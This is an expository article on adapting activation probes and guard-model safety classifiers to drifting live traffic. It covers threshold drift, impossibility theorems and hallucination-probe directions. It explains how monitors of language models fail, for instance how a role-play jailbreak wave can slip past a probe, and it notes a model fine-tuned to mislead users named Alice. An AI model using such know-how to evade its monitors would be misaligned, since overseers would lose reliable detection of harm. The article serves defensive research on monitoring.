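# Unsupervised domain adaptation for activation probes and safety classifiers

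## Probes, safety classifiers and adaptation without labels

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a large language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. The probe scores the text for some property, such as whether a request is harmful, a reply is deceptive or a stated fact is invented. Developers train probes on labelled examples and then run them on live traffic, which often looks different from the examples. Unsupervised domain adaptation is a family of statistical methods for adjusting a classifier to a new setting using unlabelled data from that setting. The methods come from statistics, computer vision and other fields where the same problem arose earlier. Each method relies on an assumption about what has changed, and whether it helps a probe depends largely on whether that assumption holds for language model activations.

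### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The length of this vector varies by model and is typically about 4,000 for a model with seven or eight billion parameters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) probes four base models, whose activations have 3,584, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers.

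To build a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through an unmodified language model, stores the activations from one layer and fits a classifier to them. A text has many tokens, but the simplest classifier needs a single vector, so the developer first pools the activations across tokens. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens of each prompt. Other probes average over the whole text, take the highest score of any token, or learn how to weight each token.

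The usual classifier is logistic regression. For an activation x it computes the score

s(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a vector with one weight for each number in the activation and b is a constant. The function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into an estimated probability that the text belongs to the class, and the probe flags the text if the score lies above a threshold. The default threshold is a score of zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half. Training picks the w and b that minimise

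Σᵢ −[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The sum is the logistic loss, which grows steeply when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong class. The last term, the L2 penalty, grows with the squared length of w and keeps the weights small; λ sets its strength.

The penalty matters because training sets are small. Tsatsos trained on 450 prompts. With fewer examples than dimensions, some linear rule will almost always separate the two classes in the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Infinitely many such rules exist, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that any of them is right. With the penalty, training selects a short w that puts no weight on directions in which the training activations never varied.

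The probe's score depends only on the component of the activation x along w, so drift at right angles to w does not change it, as Tsatsos notes. If every activation moves by the same vector δ, every score moves by w·δ.

### Guard models and the cost of monitoring

The main alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model trained to judge text. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta set the pattern by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on part of a set of 13,997 annotated prompts and responses, about half of them safe. The guard model receives a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, and generates either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates. The probability of that first word serves as a score, so a guard model has a threshold, as a probe does. Later guard models have a broader scope. *Qwen3Guard Technical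 Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that handle 119 languages and dialects, trained on over 1.19 million samples, some of them synthetic.

Running a guard model on every input takes a lot of compute. Most guard models have between one and nine billion parameters and need graphics processors to respond at a usable speed, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). A probe needs very little extra compute because the monitored model has already computed the activations. A guard model with eight billion parameters performs roughly eight billion multiplications per token, while a linear probe performs about 4,000. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute. Their probes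 ranked conversations about as well as fine-tuned or prompted medium-sized language models.

Companies now use probes in production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes for detecting cyber misuse of the company's Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to a classifier that needs more computation. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses extra computation but does not by itself block a user. False alarms still matter, because a probe that flags a fifth of all traffic saves much less computation than one that flags a fiftieth.

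### Source, target and the missing labels

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) defines a domain as a probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs and their labels. The labelled data come from the source domain, and the classifier has to work in the target domain. The paper's running example is a classifier that predicts heart disease from age and cholesterol, trained on patients of a hospital in Budapest and applied in Long Beach, California, where the age distribution is different. In the unsupervised setting, the developer has labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) from the source and unlabelled inputs zⱼ from the target, and wants to predict the labels of the zⱼ or of future inputs like them. If even a few target labels are available, the problem is called semi-supervised adaptation.

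For a probe, the xᵢ are the activations of the training texts and the zⱼ are activations from live traffic, which the service produces anyway. The developer can use the zⱼ to transform the activations, to retrain w on reweighted source examples, or to move the threshold. The developer can learn from the zⱼ how the inputs differ between the two domains, but must assume how the labels relate to the inputs in the target. Kouw and Loog conclude that any adaptive classifier therefore fails on some problem.

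Labeling production traffic is difficult because there is too much to read in full, and harmful messages are too rare for a modest random sample to contain many. People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The service has grown since, with OpenAI reporting more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. If harmful messages were about that common, a person would have to read about 400,000 random messages to find 200 harmful ones. Reading only the flagged messages is quicker, but that sample leaves out every harmful message the probe missed, which are the ones a developer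 most needs to learn about.

Labelling also takes expertise. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity specialists, since a request to attack a system can look very much like a request to defend one. Language models can do some of the labelling. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o label their evaluation data, though they discarded the examples it scored as ambiguous, which are presumably the ones near the boundary. In that study, as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting noticeably improved the probes, so where a developer can get labels, an unsupervised method has to compete with using them.

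Deception is harder still to label, because even a careful reader with unlimited time may not be able to tell whether an output is deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that calling an output strategically deceptive requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals as well as its text. One of their examples is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. Its answers are misleading, but the simplest explanation is a trained reflex. A model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what a model treats as true, so its false statement is in a sense honest. For deception, then, the target labels are missing and the source labels are also doubtful.

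Drift has several ordinary causes. Users bring new topics and write in languages that the training set covered thinly or not at all. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and using the product for a broader range of tasks over time. Inputs get longer as single questions give way to conversations of many turns or prompts that include whole code repositories, and a probe that averages over tokens then dilutes a short harmful passage with harmless text. Training data are often synthetic, written by another language model from set instructions, while real requests are messier. When the developer updates the monitored model, the same text produces different activations. Any of these can change the mix of inputs, the share that is harmful, or the activations that indicate harm, and several usually happen together.

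### Ranking and threshold

Drift can damage a probe in two ways that need different repairs. It can disrupt the ranking, so that harmful inputs no longer score above harmless ones. It can also preserve the ranking but shift the scores relative to the threshold, so that the probe flags far too many or far too few inputs.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. Two other measures evaluate the threshold, the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags) and the share of harmful inputs that the probe misses.

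Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed within each class, with a mean of 0 for harmless messages, a mean of 3 for harmful messages, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which gives a false positive rate of 1%. The service then receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| What happens to the scores | AUROC | False positive rate | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages caught |
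|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 1.0% | 9,990 | 750 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.98 | 9.2% | 92,300 | 953 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 440 | 372 |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.0% | 9,990 | 204 |

When all scores rise by 1, AUROC stays the same, but false alarms increase ninefold and the share of flags that are correct drops from 7% to 1%. When all scores fall by 1, the probe misses nearly two thirds of the harmful messages. In both cases, the developer can restore the original performance by moving the threshold by 1 in the same direction as the scores.

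Changing the threshold cannot fix the last case, because the developer would have to accept about 204,000 false alarms to catch 750 harmful messages again. This case is also the hardest to notice, since the total number of flags falls only from about 10,700 to 10,200.

When harm is rare, a developer can use unlabelled traffic to set a threshold that approximately achieves a given false positive rate. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the developer flags the top 1% of traffic, the false positive rate must lie between 0.9% and 1.0%, whatever the probe's quality. However, the developer cannot tell from unlabelled traffic how many harmful messages the new threshold lets through.

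Errors of this size occur in practice. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained linear probes on four chat models and set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. The same thresholds flagged 12% to 26% of harmless prompts from real users. Because each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but not to 12%. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false positives back to 5% or less, but it also lowered detection, because much of the earlier detection had come from thresholds that were too low for real traffic. Across twelve families of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), average detection dropped from 95% to 71% on one model, Llama-2, and from 77% to 40% on another, Vicuna.

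Missed cases can increase just as sharply. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which had supplied the training data. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because these received lower scores. The scores also separated unsafe from safe prompts less well on OR-Bench, so a new threshold would have recovered only part of the loss. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training and found that the best overall probability threshold was 0.01, far below the default of 0.5.

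Even without drift, a probe with a high AUROC may not be useful. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would be impractical for any service. It also ignores calibration and the fact that some errors are worse than others, an objection that *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) raises for medical classifiers. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues report a starker case, in which another activation-based detector, tested on Llama-2, had an AUROC of 0.94 on one family of jailbreaks but caught 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%. It caught them all at a rate of 7.6%, because their scores fell in a narrow band just below the threshold for the 5.4% rate.

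## Kinds of distribution shift and what unlabelled data cannot reveal

Whether a developer can repair a probe without target labels depends on which part of the distribution has moved. The joint distribution of an activation x and its label y factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes while the labelling rule P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a chatbot for programmers opens to the general public, and questions about cooking and travel replace much of the code. A given request is as harmful or harmless as before, but the probe must now score many requests unlike its training data.

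Under label shift, the class rates P(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. Training sets are often roughly balanced, as Llama Guard's annotated set was, but perhaps one live message in 1,000 is harmful. This difference also changes the labelling rule, P(y|x). An activation that indicates a 50% chance of harm in a balanced training set indicates only a 0.1% chance in such live traffic.

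Under conditional shift, P(x|y) changes so that the old labelling rule no longer holds. An update to the monitored model can cause this by changing the activations of both classes.

Label shift cannot change a fixed probe's false positive rate or miss rate, because each rate is calculated within a single class. The jump in the false positive rate that Tehabsim and colleagues measured on real users' prompts must therefore come from a change in the harmless prompts themselves. However, measuring either rate requires labels.

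### One set of inputs, two explanations

Suppose half of the source inputs are harmful, and a probe flags 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Then 80% of flagged source inputs and 20% of unflagged ones are harmful. In the target, the probe flags 26% of inputs.

| Assumption | Harmful share of target inputs | Harmful share of flagged inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 35.6% | 80% |
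| Label shift | 10% | 31% |

Both rows fit the observed 26% exactly, but a flag is probably right in one case and probably wrong in the other. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that the two kinds of shift cannot be told apart without target labels. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes that estimates that assume one kind tend to be clearly different from estimates that assume the other.

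Richer inputs help a little because they can reveal a cluster of a wholly new kind, which rules out label shift. Under label shift, the target inputs are a mixture of the source's harmful and harmless inputs. Covariate shift, however, is compatible with any set of unlabelled inputs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the two definitions can also overlap. If no input can belong to both classes, a change in the base rate satisfies both definitions, and the old labels stay correct.

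### A wave of jailbreaks

Real drift often combines several kinds of shift. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. About 20,000 harmless messages and 20 harmful ones involve role-play. Then a jailbreak that wraps harmful requests in a role-play scene becomes popular and adds 4,000 harmful messages a day. The base rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the typical harmful message is now a role-play scene instead of a direct request. The harmful share of role-play messages rises from 0.1% to 17%, so a probe that learned to treat role-play as a sign of harmlessness now misses most of the harmful messages. The unlabelled traffic shows only that role-play has grown by 20%, which could equally be due to more harmless role-play.

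*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of drift on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Label shift alone cannot explain the increase. The researchers sampled many of the jailbreaks from a website according to users' votes, so the dataset tracks changes in wording better than changes in how often people attempted jailbreaks.

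Piet and colleagues assume that P(y|x) stays fixed, because a prompt's label does not change over time. This is reasonable when x is the full text, but less so when x is an activation. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that covariate shift in the inputs may not remain covariate shift after a transformation that discards information, such as pooling activations over tokens. In the role-play example, every text keeps its label. But if harmful and harmless scenes produce similar activations, a change in the mix of scenes changes the probability that such an activation comes from a harmful one, which is conditional shift.

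### Conflicting names

Label shift is also called target shift or prior probability shift. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) call covariate shift "individual selection bias" in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*.

"Conditional shift" is more confusing because papers define it differently. In *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020), it means P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays fixed, and "generalized target shift" means both change. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, use "conditional shift" both for changes in P(x|y) and for differences between the two domains' labelling rules. "Concept shift" also has several meanings. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses it when both P(x|y) and P(y|x) change but P(x) or P(y) does not, while *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*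 (2021) reports that some authors use it for any difference between training and test data. Piet and colleagues list "concept drift" as a keyword even though they hold P(y|x) fixed.

From here on, conditional shift means a change in P(x|y) that also makes the old P(y|x) wrong, as in *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018). The base rate may also change.

### The same clusters with opposite labels

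Suppose every harmful prompt in a training set is hostile in tone and every harmless one is polite. Two coordinates of the activations differ between the groups, with harmful prompts near (−1, 1) and harmless prompts near (1, −1). One coordinate encodes harm and the other tone, but the training data cannot show which is which. Live traffic then includes polite harmful requests and hostile harmless ones, which form clusters near (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

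The cluster at (1, 1) is harmful if the second coordinate encodes harm, and the cluster at (−1, −1) is harmful if the first does. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, but each target input's label is reversed between them. Any classifier is therefore right about each target input in exactly one case, so its target error rates in the two cases add up to 1. More unlabelled traffic does not change this. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty gives the two coordinates weights of equal size and opposite sign, so both target clusters score about zero. Johansson and colleagues use essentially this arrangement to show that adaptation is impossible without overlap between the domains or some other assumption.

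Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general result. They consider three assumptions:

- covariate shift holds;
- the source and target inputs look similar to the chosen class of classifiers;
- some classifier in that class has low error in both domains.

The last two assumptions together are enough for successful adaptation, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. In that case, for any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling satisfies the assumptions but gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of a target error of 50% or more.

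One of their constructions shows why assuming covariate shift helps so little. It places the source inputs at odd multiples of a small number, all with label 0, and the target inputs at even multiples, all with label 1. A classifier with a single threshold can barely tell the domains apart. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both domains, yet the best source classifier is wrong on nearly all target inputs. The same problem arises with activations, because two different messages rarely produce exactly the same vector. Assuming covariate shift helps only alongside a further assumption, such as that nearby activations usually have the same label.

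Methods that use the target inputs can also increase the target error. In one version of another example from the paper, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. The classifier must predict 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, and the best threshold on the source is 0.7. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Giving more weight to source examples in that range moves the threshold to 1. This reduces the target error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are 1, but increases it from 0% to 100% if they are 0.

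*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) criticises worst-case results like these because the worst cases may be rare, and instead averages the error over a probability distribution of possible problems. It proves that any method's average error still has a lower bound, set by the uncertainty about target labels that remains after seeing all the data. In the example of tone and harm, a developer who considers both cases equally likely can do no better than 50% error on average. A developer with good reason to be 95% sure that the second coordinate encodes harm can expect an error of 5%, but that confidence has to come from knowledge outside the two datasets.

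Unlabelled data can still be valuable under some assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which a large unlabelled target sample reduces the number of source labels needed to the number required for ordinary learning. They also show that, even under very strong assumptions, the total sample size needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

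### A bound with a term nobody can measure

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every classifier h in a class H, such as all linear probes on a given layer,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the target error, the share of target inputs that h labels wrongly. The first term on the right is the source error, which the developer can estimate from held-out source data.

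The second term is half of a divergence that compares the domains only in ways that matter to H. Take two classifiers from H and find how often they disagree in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs in H:

d(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|.

The divergence does not involve labels, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. In practice, the developer trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier is, the larger the divergence.

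The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains, called h*:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

The proof takes three steps:

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. That rate exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(S, T), by the definition of the divergence.
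3. Their disagreement on the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* forming λ.

Finding λ requires target labels, because it depends on the error of candidate classifiers on the target. Researchers often assume that λ is small. Zhang (2021), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*, describes it as a term that one can expect to be negligible and disregard. However, a method that reduces the divergence can increase λ. In the tone and harm example, λ starts at 0 because one of the two coordinates classifies both domains perfectly. The divergence has its maximum value of 2, so the bound gives no guarantee. Keeping only one coordinate makes the source and target look identical and reduces the divergence to 0. λ stays at 0 if that coordinate encodes harm, but rises to 1 if it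 encodes tone. All the measurable quantities are the same in both cases.

For the same reason, there is no straightforward way to detect such a failure without labelled target data, as *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) notes. Even a few labels can reveal a complete reversal. In the example above, one labelled message from each cluster would be enough.

The bound is also loose. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds a term that depends on the sample size and the capacity of H. For a linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers, with a million unlabelled inputs from each domain and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 1.4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful for understanding what can go wrong but does not certify a probe of this size. A small overall error would also mean little when harm is rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a probe that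 never flags anything has an error of only 0.1%.

### Perfect alignment with total error

Many adaptation methods transform the activations so that source and target look alike, then train a classifier on the source labels. Zhao and colleagues show that such a method can match the source and target activations perfectly and classify every source input correctly, but still get every target input wrong.

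The source inputs are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −½. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 1½. A classifier that assigns 1 between −½ and 1½ is correct everywhere, so λ is 0 for any hypothesis class that contains this classifier. The transformation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input.

| | Source | Target |
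|---|---|---|
| Original range | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Range with label 1 | −½ to 0 | 1 to 1½ |
| Range after the transformation | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Range with label 1 after the transformation | ½ to 1 | 0 to ½ |

The two sets of inputs now match exactly, but their labels are opposite. Any classifier therefore gets each point wrong in exactly one domain, so its source and target errors add up to 1, and a classifier with zero source error has 100% target error. Without the transformation, a threshold at −½ would have labelled every target point 1 and been right half the time.

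Subtracting each domain's own mean, one of the simplest ways to adapt a probe, aligns these two domains in the same way as this transformation and reverses the labels just as completely. The base rate is 50% in both domains, so the failure comes entirely from conditional shift.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that alignment forces errors when the base rates differ. Let D_Y be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class rates of the two domains, and let D_Z be the same distance between their transformed inputs. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no values. If D_Y is at least as large as D_Z, then for any classifier on the transformed inputs

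ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)².

Better alignment makes D_Z smaller and so raises this minimum. If half of the source data is harmful, 0.1% of the target data is harmful, and alignment is perfect, the formula gives a combined error of at least 15%.

A simpler argument gives a stronger result when alignment is perfect and there are two classes. The probe must then flag the same share of inputs in both domains. If it makes no errors on the source, where half the inputs are harmful, it flags half the inputs in each domain. Only 0.1% of target inputs are harmful, so at least 49.9% of target inputs are false alarms. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, state the general rule that with perfect alignment and no source error, the target error is at least the difference between the two base rates.

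Experiments on digit images fit the theory. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to classify digits while making the source and target features indistinguishable, on four pairings of three datasets with different class rates. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, even as accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The datasets differ in more than their class rates, so these results alone do not show that class rates caused the decline, but tests on artificially unbalanced data showed a similar pattern.

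### What overlap and stable classes can exclude

The counterexamples show that adaptation needs conditions that make label reversal impossible or unlikely, not that adaptation usually fails.

One such condition is overlap, which means the source contains enough examples of every kind of input in the target. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, the original domains do not overlap at all, so the source labels carry no direct information about the target. Johansson and colleagues note that if the domains overlap and covariate shift holds, reweighting the source examples gives a consistent estimate of the target error. The overlap has to be substantial. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that their examples still hold if the source contains every target input but only at a tiny rate.

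Overlap is also a weaker requirement than perfect alignment. Wu and colleagues propose aligning the domains only until the density ratio p_t/p_s stays below a fixed limit everywhere, so that the source covers the target without matching it. When the base rate falls from 50% to 0.1%, a limit of 2 permits a perfect classifier. A rise from 0.1% to 50% requires a limit of 500, because the source has so few harmful examples. However, Johansson and colleagues observe that overlap becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows, and activations have thousands.

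Target error can also be bounded by assuming that the transformed inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls this generalized label shift. Under this assumption, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source error of the worst class. If a probe errs on no more than 2% of either class in the source, its source and target errors add up to at most 4%, whatever the target's base rate.

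They also show when alignment achieves this. The classes must occupy separate regions that keep their labels in both domains, and the target inputs must match the source inputs after reweighting for the difference in class rates. Zhao and colleagues' example violates the first condition, because after the transformation the region above ½ contains positive source inputs and negative target inputs. A developer can see from unlabelled activations whether the target forms separate clusters, but not which cluster is harmful. If harm is known to be rare, the smaller cluster is more likely to be the harmful one, though it may also be a new and harmless topic.

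A third approach is to restrict how the classes can move. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* describes conditional shift as ill-posed in general but solvable for some restricted changes, such as location-scale transformations. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) allows an invertible linear map of each class's inputs followed by translation by a constant vector, both of which can differ between classes. Further conditions are needed, because two clusters of the same shape could still swap places. An offset common to both classes cannot cause a swap, because it leaves the class direction unchanged. Several labelled source domains can also help by showing how the classes tend to vary. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) proves that the target labelling rule can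 then be recovered if the rules of all domains, including the target, vary in only a limited number of ways.

### Methods and their assumptions

Each adaptation method relies on some version of these conditions. Methods that align only P(x) assume that the labelling rules will then match too, which Zhang considers usually untrue in practice. Correcting for class rates requires label shift and a second, milder condition. For a probe with two outcomes, the condition given by Tachet des Combes and colleagues amounts to the probe flagging harmful and harmless inputs at different rates.

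| Method | What it does with unlabelled target inputs | What must hold for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising each domain | Subtracts each domain's mean and often divides by its standard deviation | The domains differ by an offset, and perhaps a rescaling, common to both classes; base rates are equal |
| Covariance alignment (CORAL) | Transforms source activations so that their covariance matches the target's | The domains differ by a linear change common to both classes that the covariances can identify; base rates are equal |
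| Subspace alignment | Matches the main directions of variation in the two domains | Those directions contain the class signal and correspond correctly across domains |
| Importance weighting | Gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target | Covariate shift; the source covers the target well |
| Class-rate correction | Estimates the target base rate and adjusts the probe's probabilities | Label shift; the probe flags the two classes at different rates |
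| Self-training | Retrains the probe on its own target predictions | Most of the predictions used are correct, as when drift is gradual |
| Optimal transport | Moves source activations onto target activations at the lowest total cost | The cheapest matching pairs inputs of the same class; base rates are equal |
| Adversarial alignment | Learns features from which a second classifier cannot identify the domain | Aligned inputs have the same labels, so λ stays small; base rates are equal |

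## How the class signal moves in language model activations

Each of these methods assumes that the classes move in a certain way between source and target. Researchers have studied how the classes move by training a probe on one labelled dataset and testing it on another. Because both datasets are labelled, the researchers can see changes that a developer with only unlabelled traffic has to guess.

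### Four kinds of change

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the mean activations of the negative and positive classes, and let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the class direction.

The simplest change is an offset, which adds the same vector c to every target activation. It leaves the class direction and AUROC unchanged but puts the source threshold in the wrong place.

A change of scale stretches or shrinks the activations. If every coordinate grows by the same factor, the probe still ranks examples in the same order, and only its threshold needs to change. If some coordinates grow more than others, the ranking can change too, because the probe's weights were fitted to the original scales.

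A rotation turns the class direction by an angle θ. Suppose both classes form round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, D standard deviations apart, and the probe's weights point along the source's class direction. In the target, the probe picks up only the part of the class gap that lies along its weights, a share cos θ, while the spread of the scores stays the same. From this, Tsatsos derives a prediction for the ranking, which amounts to

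AUROC = Φ(D cos θ / √2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would fall to 0.92 after a rotation of 30°, to 0.79 after 60° and to 0.5 after 90°. Beyond 90°, it would rank harmful inputs below harmless ones.

Finally, the probe may have learned the wrong concept, such as hostile tone instead of harm. It can then fail even if the direction that encodes harm has not moved.

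| Change | Effect on the probe | Label-free methods that could repair it in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Offset common to both classes | Same ranking, misplaced threshold | Subtracting each domain's mean |
| Rescaling common to both classes | Misplaced threshold; worse ranking if coordinates change by different factors | Standardising each domain, CORAL |
| Rotated class direction | Worse or reversed ranking | CORAL or subspace alignment, if the whole cloud of activations turned too; self-training, if the rotation was gradual |
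| Unintended concept | Ranking fails where concept and label come apart | Importance weighting, if the source contains enough counterexamples; otherwise none |

A researcher with target labels can tell most of these apart. If AUROC stays the same but the error rates at the old threshold change, the cause is probably an offset or a rescaling. If AUROC falls but a new probe trained on target labels works well, the activations still contain the information and the old probe uses the wrong direction. If one probe trained on both domains works well in both, they share a direction that training on source data alone did not find.

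### Hallucination directions that differ between datasets

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured class directions in three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). They used 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 20,000 from HaluEval-Dialogue and 5,848 from FaithDial, another dialogue set. In these paired examples, the model reads a supplied text, either factual or hallucinated, and the probe reads the activation at the last token. They then gave a classifier different parts of the activation and averaged the results over all nine model-dataset combinations.

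| Part of the activation | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| All dimensions, with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| All dimensions, without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Class direction and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Class direction only | 0.834 |
| All dimensions except the class direction | 0.499 |

The fall to chance in the last row is close to a mathematical necessity. Once the class direction is removed, both classes have the same mean in the training data, and the logistic loss is then lowest with all weights at zero. The result for the class direction alone is more informative, because detection is fairly good with only one number out of roughly 4,000. A small neural network did no better than the penalised linear probe, with a difference of at most 0.002 in any combination, so the classes seem to differ mainly in their means.

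The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 also matters for adaptation, because a good probe depends on the noise as well as on the class direction and can therefore get worse when only the noise changes. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ, the best weights are Σ⁻¹δ, which favour directions with little noise. Lee and colleagues estimated these weights with shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which stabilises the estimate of Σ, and reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap. Equalising the variance of all directions before training (whitening) lowered AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790, because it amplified noise in directions that barely vary. Methods that rescale activations can lower AUROC in the same way.

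The class direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance, which makes its movements hard to see without labels. If a share π of inputs is positive, the overall covariance is

Σ + π(1 − π) δδᵀ.

Only the second term involves the class direction. For balanced classes 1.5 standard deviations apart, a typical gap in this study, that term accounts for about a third of the variance along δ and so at most about 1% of the total variance. When one input in 1,000 is positive, the term shrinks 250-fold, to roughly 0.004% of the total. A method that compares covariances can then detect a rotation of the whole cloud of activations, but it can barely detect a rotation of the class direction alone.

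Such rotations between datasets are large. The mean absolute cosine between the class directions of two datasets was 0.131 for Llama, 0.117 for Mistral and 0.101 for Qwen, or angles of 82° to 84°. Two random directions would give about 0.013, so the class directions are weakly aligned. If the classes formed round Gaussian clouds, a probe whose direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the target dataset's class direction would have an AUROC of 0.58 instead of 0.95. Mistral probes adapted with 500 labelled target examples still had a mean AUROC of 0.703 across datasets, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

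Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination have different directions. As evidence, they cite a mean cosine of 0.849 between the directions for two halves of TruthfulQA that contain different question categories. But the halves also share a format and writing style, so a probe that relies on dataset quirks would produce the same result. The two dialogue sets provide somewhat better evidence for their view. If format were the main cause, these sets should have the most similar directions, but theirs are the least similar in all three models, with cosines of 0.075 to 0.098.

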